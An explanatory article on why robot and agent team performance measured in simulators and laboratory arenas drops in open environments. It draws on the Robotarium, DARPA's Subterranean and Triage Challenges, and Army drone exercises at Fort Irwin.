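# Why multi-robot and multi-agent results fail to transfer from testbeds to open environments

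## What a testbed result says about a team

A multi-robot system is a group of two or more robots that work on a shared task, such as searching a collapsed building or moving stock around a warehouse. "Multi-agent system" is a broader term that also covers teams of simulated characters or programs built on language models. Engineers use teams when a job is too large for one machine or must continue after a machine breaks. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Engineers write some policies by hand and produce others through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together by trial and error to increase a reward.

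Developers usually try a team out first in a testbed, a setting they control, such as a simulator, an instrumented laboratory arena or a software benchmark. The team is often meant for use in an open environment, whose layout, conditions and other actors the developers neither control nor fully know in advance. Teams that do well in a testbed often do worse outside it, as roboticists have long known. Sofge's 2012 workshop announcement, *Many-Robot Systems*, described plenty of theory and online videos of remarkable feats, but few systems that had got past the prototype demonstration.

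### What testbeds supply

A simulator is a program that stands in for both the robots and their surroundings. It stores every position as a number, so the team can have exact positions without measuring them. Messages arrive unless someone has programmed losses, and all agents usually advance together, one step at a time. The physics is simplified too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of motor torque, which depends on battery voltage. That voltage drops under load and as the battery ages, but simulators rarely model this. A real robot can therefore run short of torque just when it accelerates hard.

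In a motion-capture arena, cameras track markers on real robots. Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 23 small testbeds, including several they had built, in *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Reported position errors are below 1 millimeter in two arenas with high-end cameras and below 0.2 millimeters in a third. A cheaper camera system at the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab in Germany is accurate to within 3 centimeters. An ordinary GPS receiver outdoors is typically off by meters. The German lab also synchronizes its network components, which reduces the effect of communication delay.

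Real hardware brings back some of the disturbances that simulators leave out. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), the move from simulator to arena added changing light, hidden markers, uneven friction and late messages. But these are still the conditions of one room. Xu, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms*, warn that small testbeds may not reproduce the interference, delay and packet loss of full-scale networks, and that they struggle to model mixed traffic.

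The Robotarium, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a robot arena for researchers who don't have their own. They upload code from anywhere, the lab's robots run it, and the lab sends back data and video. When it opened, Georgia Tech (2017) described it as a $2.5 million facility funded by the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The arena measures 12 by 14 feet, according to Georgia Tech's *Robotarium*. Hundreds of users had submitted work by the time *The Robotarium* (Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) described how the lab automates its operation.

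*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes the original design, in which the testbed did much of the robot team's work. An overhead camera tracked every robot. The robots carried no distance sensors because the server could calculate from the tracked positions what such sensors would have measured. The user's control code also ran on that server and sent each robot its velocity over Wi-Fi, so even an algorithm meant to be decentralized ran in one place. Each robot needed about 3 kilobytes per second, so the radio link, at a nominal 54 megabits per second, could in theory have served more than two thousand robots, while the arena had twenty.

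The Robotarium's server also runs a safety layer that requires every pair of robots to stay at least a minimum distance apart. In each control cycle, it solves a small optimization problem to find the velocity commands closest to the user's that respect those distances. If no collision is near, the user's commands go through unchanged. Pickem and colleagues reported three experiments from outside universities. Two of them treated robots as points in the plane and had no collision avoidance of their own, and they succeeded because the Robotarium provided it. Zero collisions in the Robotarium is therefore weak evidence that the same policy would avoid collisions without the safety layer.

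Software benchmarks use no hardware. Researchers often score jointly trained agents on games such as the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, and *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such environments often leave out robot dynamics and collision avoidance. Benchmarks for language-model agents fix the task, the tools and the scoring.

| | Positions | Links | Ground | Timing | Partners |
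|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact | Perfect unless the designer adds faults | As modeled, often flat | All agents step together | Usually copies or scripted agents |
| Motion-capture arena | Within millimeters or centimeters | Short indoor links | Level floor | Often synchronized clocks | The laboratory's own robots |
| Robotarium | Overhead tracking | One server commands every robot | Level arena surface | One control loop for all | All run the same user's code |
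| Software benchmark | Part of the input, where they matter | Messages arrive intact | None | Fixed steps or turns | Fixed, or trained together |

These arrangements are typical, but a designer can deliberately remove any of them. If a team has never been tested without them, its results are no evidence that it can work without them.

### Measuring the gap

Write J(π, E) for the performance of policy π in environment E. Aljalbout and colleagues use the expected discounted return: add up the rewards of a run, count later rewards for somewhat less, and average over many runs. The share of missions completed would do as well. The transfer gap is then a difference of two such values on the same measure:

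G(π) = J(π, testbed) − J(π, open environment)

Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference. Keeping the sign is more informative because teams sometimes do better after the move. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), physical robots beat their simulated counterparts on a speed-control mission, so the gap for that mission was negative.

A multi-robot method developed in simulation has to work first on physical robots (the sim-to-real gap) and then outside the laboratory (the lab-to-field gap). A successful run in an arena shows only that it has crossed the sim-to-real gap. A method that goes straight from simulation to outdoor tests can face both gaps at once. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes a collision-checking method for drone swarms and other robot groups whose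 principles had passed tests only in simulation. Outdoors, the method turned out to depend heavily on the hardware that ran it.

The gap in performance is distinct from the difference between the simulator and the real world, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the reality gap. A crude simulator does no harm if the policy tolerates its errors, but even a very accurate one can give misleading results if the policy is sensitive to its remaining errors.

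### One robot's share and the team's

For a single robot, the dynamics of the world are a function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the robot takes action a. For a team of n robots the function is joint:

T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The next state depends on every robot's action, but robot 1 chooses only a₁, so the other robots' actions are part of its environment. If a wet floor makes robot 2 brake late, robot 1's environment changes too, even if robot 1 is on a dry patch and working properly. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that small errors in sensing or timing can spread from robot to robot in a swarm and change the group's behavior while each robot executes its program correctly.

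This suggests splitting the gap in two. Solo trials in the open environment measure how well each robot does there alone. Combining those results by the rule of the task, and assuming that the robots affect one another as they did in the testbed, gives a predicted team score, J_solo. The individual part of the gap is J(testbed) − J_solo, the loss from each robot's own troubles. The coordination part is J_solo − J(open environment), the loss that appears only when the robots act on one another. The split is only a way of accounting for the loss, and it requires extra trials, but it helps a team decide what to fix, since better wheels will do little for robots that block each other in a doorway.

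The Robotarium shows how the error in individual robots' motion can look small while errors that affect coordination go unmeasured. Pickem and colleagues fitted their simulator to recorded motion (the real robots turned at less than half the rate the uncorrected model predicted) and then found an average difference of 5 millimeters between simulated and real paths. They measured the distance from the robot's position at each moment to the nearest point anywhere on the simulated path, so a robot that follows the right path two seconds late shows no error. That is a reasonable test for one robot, but the delay may be the only error that matters when two robots must take turns at a crossing.

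Jain and colleagues supply the measurements. They trained teams with four learning algorithms on eight tasks and ran more than 200 trials on the real Robotarium. In a task where robots find and tag fixed landmarks, the average number tagged changed by at most 0.4 between simulator and arena, whichever algorithm had trained the team. In a task where robots chase a prey that reacts to them, the results came apart:

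| Average tags on the prey | Simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| PQN | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| QMIX | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| MAPPO | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| IPPO | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The robots, the arena and the single-robot model were the same in both tasks. Jain and colleagues watched the runs and saw that the chase was different because a slight shift in a robot's position could send the prey another way, after which the real and simulated runs had little in common. Each real-world figure averages only five runs, and the error margins are too wide for any single row to prove much. A repeat with fifteen trials each for PQN and QMIX showed changes in the same directions. PQN fell from 3.0 tags in simulation to 1.6 on real robots, while QMIX rose from 0.3 to 2.6, an improvement that the simulated results gave no reason to expect. Jain and colleagues conclude that simulating single robots accurately does not guarantee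 an accurate simulation of several.

### Eight robots

Teamwork changes the size of the gap between testbed and field performance, even when the job requires no coordination. Suppose eight robots fail independently, and each completes its share of a job with probability 0.95 in the testbed and 0.85 in the field. Each robot's individual success rate is ten percentage points lower in the field.

If the job needs all eight, the team succeeds with probability p⁸, where p is the reliability of one robot. That falls from 66% to 27%, a gap of 39 points. If any five will do, the team succeeds whenever five, six, seven or eight robots do:

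P = Σ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 8

where C(8, k) counts the ways to pick the k robots that succeed. Now the fall is from almost 100% to about 98%, and a team-level test could easily miss it.

| Reliability of one robot | All eight needed | Any five suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66% | 99.96% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 97.9% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% |
| 0.65 | 3% | 70.6% |

So redundancy hides the gap at first. Losing the next ten points of individual reliability lowers the five-of-eight team's score by about nine points, and losing ten more lowers it by another eighteen. A team that scores 98% in the field may have reliability to spare or may be close to the point where its score starts to fall quickly, and the team score alone is not enough to tell which.

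If the team that needs all eight had managed only 15% in the field, the individual part of its gap would still be 39 points, and the coordination part would be the remaining 12.

These figures assume that the robots fail independently. Suppose instead that the 15% failure rate comes entirely from one shared event, such as a radio outage that stops every robot at once. Each robot would still succeed in 85% of its solo trials, but the team would succeed 85% of the time under either rule. That is far better than 27% for the team that needs every robot, but worse than 98% for the team with spares.

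### Why swarms have stayed in the laboratory

A robot swarm is a large team without a leader, in which each robot acts on local sensing and messages from nearby robots. In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) wrote that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment of one. They attributed much of this to hardware. The common research robots are small and cheap, with noisy sensors and unreliable actuators, so researchers simplify the task until the robots can manage it. In one standard task, aggregation, the robots only gather in one place, which has little practical use. Another is foraging, or bringing objects home. Foraging would be useful in a warehouse, but in typical experiments the robots carry no real objects.

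Density is another problem. Laboratory swarms are crowded, while the swarms people imagine for search and rescue or ocean cleaning would be sparse, and Kegeleirs and Birattari note that sparse swarms need different control strategies. Eight robots in an arena the size of the Robotarium have about 2 square meters each. Spread over one hectare, they have 1,250 square meters each, and if they wander at random with the same speed and sensing range, they meet roughly 640 times less often. A rule that depends on meeting neighbors then mostly stops working, even if every robot functions correctly.

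They argue that shared facilities only partly solve the problem of hardware costs, because users of the Robotarium cannot physically handle the robots and the arena does not easily accommodate complex missions or changed surroundings. Success on one physical robot also does not guarantee success on a different model of robot, a problem they call the deployment gap.

Kegeleirs and Birattari also criticize the field's definition of a swarm. By convention, a swarm is fault-tolerant, flexible and scalable, and gets these properties from redundancy, self-organization and purely local sensing and communication. They argue that researchers narrow their experiments so that their systems still count as swarms, often assume the properties without testing them, and avoid hybrids with some central control that might work better in practice.

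If central control disqualifies a system, the centrally run fleets already in regular service cannot count, so the headline finding of an empty record follows partly from the definition. The finding also comes from a perspective article rather than a systematic search, and companies do not publish everything they run. It is decent evidence that leaderless swarms had not caught on in industry by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that robot teams in general cannot work outside the laboratory.

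## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge: one task, simulated and real

Measuring a transfer gap directly is expensive with full-sized robots, but the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) came close to doing it with the Subterranean Challenge between 2018 and 2021. Teams used robots to search mines, underground buildings and caves for hidden objects. The physical track, called Systems, used real robots on real courses, while the virtual track simulated both. A correct report of an object earned one point in either track.

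### The task

DARPA's *SubT* describes the intended users as a small group of people about to enter an unknown underground space, such as a collapsed mine. The robots had to find out what was inside. DARPA hid mannequins representing survivors, along with phones, backpacks, drills, ropes and other objects, and filled some rooms with gas. A report scored one point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five meters of its true position. Each team had a fixed number of reports, so wrong guesses used up chances to score.

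To score a point, a robot had to reach an object, recognize it, and map its surroundings accurately enough to locate it. The report then had to get back to base. The score is therefore a fair measure of whether a team would be useful, but it is hard to tell from a low score what went wrong.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of the physical final. Each team had 30 minutes to set up and then 60 minutes to find as many of 40 objects as it could. Only one person, the human supervisor, could manage the robots during the run. The supervisor could look at the images robots sent back before reporting an object, and could also drive the robots manually. One team, Coordinated Robotics, sometimes relied on manual driving in narrow areas. In the virtual track, nobody could intervene after the start.

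DARPA held separate events for tunnels in August 2019 and for urban spaces in February 2020. It canceled the physical cave event because of the COVID-19 pandemic and held that event only in simulation. The final took place in September 2021 at the Mega Cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on an 880-meter course that combined all three settings. DARPA designed the course, so it was less open than a real disaster site, but the teams did not know the layout, and it could change during a run.

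### The simulator

Open Robotics, which develops the widely used Gazebo simulator, built the virtual track. According to its *DARPA SubT Final Competition*, staff used laser scanners and photographs to copy the competition arenas and the robots. They also made rock block the simulated Wi-Fi and let passing robots set off rock falls, effects that most simulators leave out. *CERBERUS* (2022), an earlier account of the team that later won the physical final, adds that physical-track teams supplied models of their own robots for others to use in the virtual track. Virtual teams chose their robots and sensors within a limited budget and submitted finished software. The virtual final involved 58 robots from nine teams and took 7,781 hours of computation.

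The simulation was still easier than the real underground courses in some ways. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes the drones of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team built around the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) that competed in both tracks. Drones estimate their motion partly with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Propeller vibration and gusts of wind corrupt the readings on a real drone, but they did not affect the simulated sensor. In simulation, CTU could therefore use a positioning method that combined inertial readings with laser scans and hardly drifted. Its real drones used a different method that drifted more.

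In the virtual cave event, CTU found that some ground robots worked better in simulation than in reality and others worked worse, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021). The simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, worked better than the real one. The team also drove it faster than it dared to underground, because there were no expensive sensors to break, and each Husky could explore up to 3 kilometers of cave in one run. CTU's tracked robots were much less useful in simulation than in reality. Practice was slow because the simulation ran at about 3% of real time, so a one-hour mission took 30 to 40 hours.

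### The 2021 scores

Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event* lists the results of both finals. The virtual totals are much larger than the physical ones because each virtual team ran three times in each of eight worlds, while each physical score comes from a single prize run. Dividing a virtual total by 24 gives an average per run that is roughly comparable to a physical score.

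| Team | Physical, one run | Virtual, total of 24 runs | Virtual, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | – | – |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | – | – |
| MARBLE | 18 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Explorer | 17 | – | – |
| CoSTAR | 13 | – | – |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | 215 | 9.0 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | 212 | 8.8 |
| Robotika | 2 | 135 | 5.6 |
| Dynamo | – | 223 | 9.3 |
| BARCS | – | 152 | 6.3 |
| SODIUM-24 Robotics | – | 69 | 2.9 |
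| Flying Fitches | – | 28 | 1.2 |
| COLLEMBOLA | – | 13 | 0.5 |

The top two teams in the physical competition each found 23 of the 40 objects. According to Robohub, CERBERUS won the tie because CSIRO Data61 reported its last object slightly later. Explorer finished fourth, although *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reports that it explored more of the course's sectors than any other team.

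Dynamo, the virtual winner, was one man with a team of simulated quadcopters. He needed no workshop, spare parts or pit crew, which is an advantage of simulation as a way into the field. Dynamo did not compete in the physical track, so its win doesn't show how well the software would have worked on real drones.

### How far the two rankings agree

Four teams entered both the simulated and the underground final. CTU beat Coordinated Robotics and Robotika in simulation and again underground, where those two tied. Of the four, MARBLE came last in simulation and first by a wide margin underground.

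Four teams make six pairs. The two tracks put two of the pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, and the sixth pair tied underground. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

τ = (2 − 3) / 6 ≈ −0.17

Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings a value near 0. By this measure, the virtual final did not help predict the order of the physical final.

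Four teams are too few to establish that result, though it would be striking if it held up. Two unrelated rankings of four teams would agree perfectly one time in 24. All three disagreements involve MARBLE, which scored about 1 point per run in simulation and 18 underground, a transfer gap of roughly −17 points. MARBLE may have put little work into its virtual entry, so the gap doesn't show that a real cavern is easier than a simulated one.

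Money also complicates the comparison, because virtual teams all chose from the same robot models while physical teams had to buy or build their robots. In the physical final, all six DARPA-funded teams scored at least 7, and the two self-funded teams scored 2 each. Robotika, which was self-funded, used only custom wheeled robots, while DARPA-funded MARBLE had Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spots as well as Huskies. Better hardware probably explains part of the difference. But funding also reflected skill, since CTU paid its own way at first and won DARPA's support by doing well in the first two events.

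The physical scores are also noisy, because each comes from a single run. Suppose each of the 40 objects gave a team an independent chance of scoring a point. The standard deviation would then be about 2.4 points for a team that scored 7 and about 1.4 for a team that scored 2. CTU's five-point lead over Coordinated Robotics would be 1.8 standard deviations of the difference, which could fairly easily be luck. MARBLE's eleven-point lead over CTU would be 2.8 standard deviations. Real runs must vary more, since a robot that crashes in the third minute loses every object it would have found later.

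The most serious problem is that the transfer gap G(π) compares one policy π in two environments, and these teams did not run the same policy in both. The same scoring rule applied to CTU in simulation and underground, but much of its system was different. In simulation, it used five drones and two ground robots whose main job was to drop radio relays. Underground, it used three drones and several kinds of wheeled, tracked and legged robots, with different positioning software and a human supervisor.

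### The copied course

A better comparison is possible for two of the teams. One of the eight virtual worlds was a model of the physical final course. Three others were models of a research mine, an unfinished nuclear power plant and a narrow cave system. The remaining four consisted of ready-made tiles that teams already knew from the practice and qualifying rounds. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* gives the top three teams' scores for each world, which work out per run as follows:

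| Points per run | Four tile worlds | Four other worlds | Copy of the final course | Physical final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | – |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 12.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 11.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2 |

(The copy of the final course is one of the four other worlds, so the second column includes it.)

The three teams together scored 57% less in the unfamiliar worlds than in the tile worlds, although the simulator, robots, physics and software were the same. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* attributes the drop to the missing tiles. *SubTGraph* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial caves for testing robots, also reports that virtual competitors did better in synthetic worlds than in scanned ones and asked for a tool to produce more varied caves.

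The unfamiliar worlds may also have been harder, because they were narrower or had fewer objects within reach. But Dynamo was first of the three teams in the tile worlds and last in the others, while Coordinated Robotics went from last to first. This is some evidence that difficulty wasn't the whole explanation, since harder worlds would lower every team's score but not necessarily change their order. It seems more likely that Dynamo had tuned its software to the tiles, although its all-drone team may have suited the tile worlds for some other reason.

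CTU averaged 5.7 points on the simulated copy of the course and scored 7 on the real one, so it had no visible gap. Coordinated Robotics fell from an average of 6.7 to 2, a loss of about 70%. But these are raw points, and if the copy held fewer than 40 objects, CTU may have found a larger share of them in simulation than underground. The physical team also had a person to help it.

This comparison also weakens one of the two agreements in the overall ranking. CTU beat Coordinated Robotics both in the virtual total and on the real course, but its virtual lead was only 3 points out of more than 200. Coordinated Robotics was ahead on the virtual world that most resembled the real course, so the more faithful map did not give a better prediction for this pair.

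### How CTU's three drones came down

The physical scores show that something went wrong for CTU and Coordinated Robotics, and *UAVs Beneath the Surface* describes what happened to CTU's drones on each flight. CTU had already tested the drones in the field before the final, in ruined buildings, humid caves and a disused underground fortress.

The first drone took off two minutes into the run, right after the first ground robot. It reached the main junction, looked ten meters into the tunnel branch, turned back and flew into the cave branch. There it hit one of CTU's own Spots, after flying 69 meters in three minutes. This was a coordination failure that could not have happened in a solo trial.

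The next drone took off at 36 minutes and searched the urban branch. On the way it flew through a corridor with long, plain walls. A laser scanner measures the distance to such walls well, but each stretch looks like the next, so successive scans give little indication of how far the drone has moved along the corridor. The drone's position estimate drifted and corrupted its map. Eventually every viewpoint it might have flown to looked blocked, and it hovered until its battery ran out.

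That was an individual failure, and even many simulated runs could hardly have revealed it. The clean inertial readings in the virtual track had let CTU use a positioning method that copes with places of this kind.

The third drone took off at 46 minutes and 30 seconds and flew into the tunnel branch, where a movable wall closed off its way back. It continued through a cluttered corridor and hit a thin metal rod that stuck out from the wall. The software had marked the rod's location as occupied when some of the laser's rays hit it, but marked it as free again when other rays passed through the same space and hit the wall behind. The planner then sent the drone through that space. This too was an individual failure, because the drone would have hit the rod even if it had been the only robot in the building.

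The three drones covered 492 meters between them. In the virtual final, a single CTU drone flew 3,560 meters in one run.

CTU found a second coordination fault in its field work. When a drone passed a ground robot that carried a different model of laser scanner, the ground robot's beams produced false points in the drone's measurements. The drone's filter used brightness to identify false points, but these were as bright as real ones, so they entered the map as obstacles. Both machines were working as designed, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the fault.

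Even a drone that flew well could lose points later in the process. Seven objects appeared in the drones' camera images, and the recognition software detected six. It discarded one of those, a phone, because it required at least four detections and the phone had shown up in a single frame. It labeled a mannequin as a cube and sent the supervisor the wrong picture, so nobody could correct the error. It also labeled a drill as a backpack, but it sent the right picture and the supervisor reported a drill. The base received enough information to earn a point for four of the seven objects.

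The drill correction shows how the supervisor could hide a fault in the robots. In the virtual track, CTU had to write a program to choose which reports to send, and no one would have looked at the picture. The drones also repeated one another's work. All three detected the same drill, and only two of the five objects they confirmed between them were ones that no other robot on the team had found.

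Two of the three drone losses, those caused by the drifting map and the invisible rod, were individual failures that solo field trials could have exposed. The third, the collision with the Spot, was a coordination failure, which only a trial with several robots could have exposed. One team's drones in one run are too few to estimate the usual proportions of each kind of failure.

### The Triage Challenge

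DARPA has since run a second competition of this kind, in which drones and ground robots search for casualties and assess their injuries. Its first event, in 2024, again had a virtual and a physical track. The physical one took place in Perry, Georgia, on three courses that simulated an airplane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield, according to DARPA (2024). The results in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* show that four teams again entered both tracks:

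| Team | Virtual score | Physical score | The three physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 369 | 84.0 | 77, 52, 91 |
| Engineering Dynamics | 334 | 31.0 | 0, 62, 0 |
| UAS-DTU | 103 | 40.5 | 13, 54, 27 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This time the tracks rank five of the six pairs of teams in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.67. Three of those five agreements arise only because TTT scored nothing in either track and so ranked below every other team. Without TTT, the tracks agree on two pairs and disagree on one. That is better than in 2021, but the sample is just as small. Coordinated Robotics, whose performance had collapsed underground in 2021, led these four teams in both tracks.

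The individual runs are more informative than the rankings. Leaving TTT aside, six teams made 36 virtual runs, and none scored zero. Ten teams made 30 physical runs, and ten of those runs scored zero. Some of the zeros may belong to teams that never got started on a course, but real robots can fail that way too. Coordinated Robotics' six virtual runs all scored between 359 and 377, while its physical runs ranged from 52 to 91. Differences between the three physical courses explain some of that spread. Still, the virtual scores alone would have given a developer little idea of how often physical runs score zero.

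DARPA dropped the virtual track after 2024, so there is no later comparison between simulated and real scores. The 2025 event still helps to judge the earlier ones, because nine teams ran on two physical courses, a crashed transport plane and a night ambush. DART came first at the plane crash and fourth in the ambush, while UAS-DTU came sixth and second. Of the 36 pairs of teams, 25 finished in the same order on both courses, 10 finished in opposite orders and one tied, which gives a tau of 0.42. Among the six teams with the highest totals, nine of the 15 pairs finished in opposite orders.

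The ranking on one real course was a mediocre guide to the ranking on another at the same event, and it would be unreasonable to expect a simulator to do better. This weakens the case against the Subterranean Challenge's virtual track, because some of the disagreement in 2021 could have arisen between any two courses, simulated or not. It also makes a team's place on one physical course weak evidence about its place on the next.

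The Triage Challenge ended with a physical final in Texas in November 2026. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team that had come third in 2024 and second in 2025, won the $1.5 million prize with drones and three Spot robots. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes one scenario, a tornado at an outdoor market, with 54 simulated casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars or out in the open. *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that medics who worked with the robots found all the simulated casualties, while medics without them found about half. This comparison shows that the robots helped medics a great deal in a staged disaster with smoke, darkness and hidden victims, but it doesn't measure the robots' transfer gap.

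The final also separated the causes of a low score better than the Subterranean Challenge did. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams first took a series of tests, each covering a single function. One test scored only how fast the robots found casualties. Another gave the robots the casualties' positions in advance and scored only the first assessment of each casualty's condition. Teams then entered a full exercise with medics. A team that did well in the separate tests but badly in the exercise would know to look at how its robots and medics worked together.

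Fabbretti writes that the robots still needed human supervision for about 40% of their routes. DARPA's rules gave 15 bonus points to teams whose robots ran autonomously for at least 60% of the exercise, so the figure may come from that threshold rather than from a measurement.

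## Outdoor trials of drones, boats and ground robots

DARPA built the courses for both of its competitions and scored every run. Military exercises are rougher, with weather, a live opponent and other units competing for the same airspace, and few produce a score. In most, soldiers fly each drone by hand, so failures provide evidence about batteries, cooling or supply but very little about team algorithms. A trial tests team algorithms directly only when software divides the work among the machines or keeps them out of one another's way.

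### Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, from July 20 to 29, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand forces evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. They fought an American regiment that played the enemy and chose its own moves. According to The Telegraph, the temperature reached 50.5°C.

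Much of what is known about the failures comes from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026) retells in Chinese. About 9,700 troops took part. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. The sun forced one sergeant's drone to land when it should have been circling overhead. He said a gust could push a drone into a hillside, and drones lost their signal when they flew behind a peak.

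DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* describes the same troubles, based on the outlet's own four days of reporting at Fort Irwin. The two outlets' accounts overlap because both interviewed the same sergeant, but senior Army leaders and Anduril, which makes his Bolt-M drone, also acknowledged the overheating.

Anduril also said it had tested the Bolt-M in heat and cold before the exercise. A hot chamber can reproduce the air temperature, but at Fort Irwin electronics also sat in direct sun on hot rock, and the drones then hovered while their operators looked for targets. The sergeant told DefenseScoop that he had to keep the drone moving because it overheated if it stayed up too long. A test that left out any of these conditions would have underestimated the overheating. Another drone at the exercise, the hybrid-electric Perimeter 8, has water cooling and worked day and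 night, so at least one manufacturer had solved the heat problem through design.

Soldiers kept flights short to save batteries, avoid losing drones and fit into the brief periods when the airspace was free. The sergeant had flown the Bolt-M less than half of its advertised range of more than 12 miles, and the Journal reported that flights lasted at most half of the drones' maximum endurance, but neither figure measures how far the drones could have flown.

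The cause of a slow launch is also uncertain. The Journal described a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions that took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder said that three minutes is normal, that the drones were more than three years old, and that untrained operators or another firm's radio parts can cause delays. The division had kept manufacturers out of the training area so that its soldiers would fight without their help, which made it hard to tell a malfunction from a mistake.

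The weight of the equipment limited how long the drones could fly, a problem that no arena would have revealed. On their first day, a group of scouts tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, and the climb exhausted them. After that they took two batteries, which gave them less than a fifth of the flying time before someone had to go back down.

The drones were still useful. One platoon leader had lost two armored vehicles by the first day, but his soldiers set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves. A scout team had no crashes after it started using a tripod-mounted antenna to extend its drone's range. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a larger Shadow drone kept its connection while the enemy tried to jam it.

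Nearly all of this concerns separately piloted machines. The main exception was three drones linked by swarm software, which let one operator in a cavalry troop fly them together. The troop's commander liked that this freed other soldiers for other work, but nobody has published a measure of how well the three drones coordinated. A swarm of five small drones had to turn back for flight safety when three Black Hawk helicopters carrying senior officials entered its airspace, so the incident is not evidence of a fault in the swarm's software. An Army spokesperson told the Journal that the exercise was meant to let selected units try out drones, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons.

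### The network that worked

The Army also tested Next Generation Command and Control at Fort Irwin, a system that moves data between units and gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* reports that military leaders judged it effective and planned to give it to larger units. The division's commander said it let his troops see where friendly soldiers were and where they believed the enemy was, so they could maneuver and fire faster. Axios also reports that some soldiers had trouble with connectivity and overheating. In the Journal's report, an officer said the new data tools cut the time he needed to plan and pass on a mission by two-thirds.

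Both accounts can be true because the drones and the network were largely separate systems, so the network could do well while the drones sat idle. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to the network, but every soldier DefenseScoop asked said either that the drones weren't connected or that he didn't know.

The Army's verdict also came before its evaluators had finished their analysis. According to Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, a team of more than 100 people simulated part of the network load by generating messages from neighboring divisions and from enemy forces too large to assemble in the desert. This was a sensible way to test capacity, but the Army was still developing its models of lost and degraded connections, so the test included only those that the live jamming and the hills produced.

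### Forty-two drones wanted, four flown

Ten months earlier, in September 2025, the commander of a parachute regiment in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at the same time at the same base, but he got four. He blamed batteries, generators and radio interference. DroneXL (2026) gives these figures in its retelling of the original report, Trimble's *U.S. Army Drone Dominance Vision Meets Reality In Training Exercises*, in Aviation Week.

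Each battery lasted 28 to 29 minutes in flight and took two and a half hours to recharge. If a unit has N batteries, each of which flies for f minutes and charges for c minutes, the number of drones it can keep in the air continuously is at most:

n = N × f / (f + c)

The regiment had expected 20 "double-charging batteries" to be enough. With 20 batteries, f = 28.5 and c = 150, the formula gives a limit of 3.2 drones in the air at once. If the phrase refers to 20 chargers that each hold two batteries, the limit is about eight. Keeping 42 drones up would have taken roughly 263 batteries, assuming instant battery changes and steady power. The regiment didn't have steady power, because its generators struggled whenever soldiers moved them.

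A short burst of flight is easier than sustained operation. With 42 charged batteries, a unit could fly 42 drones for half an hour, but would then wait two and a half hours for the next flight. A demonstration can be run this way, but it would provide very little evidence about how the drones would perform in an eight-day battle.

The drones' ground stations jammed one another unless soldiers placed them more than 35 feet apart, a radio problem that a trial of any single drone would not have revealed. With one station per drone, 42 drones would need a line of stations over 1,400 feet long or a block of about 175 by 210 feet, but paratroopers normally keep their positions compact.

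Eleven operators and seven electronic-warfare specialists used the four drones to find targets for 44% of the 2,692 mortar rounds fired in eight days of simulated combat. The umpires credited the drones with 241 casualties, three tanks and 13 troop carriers. The drones also found 399 targets that nobody attacked, because the unit couldn't process the reports fast enough.

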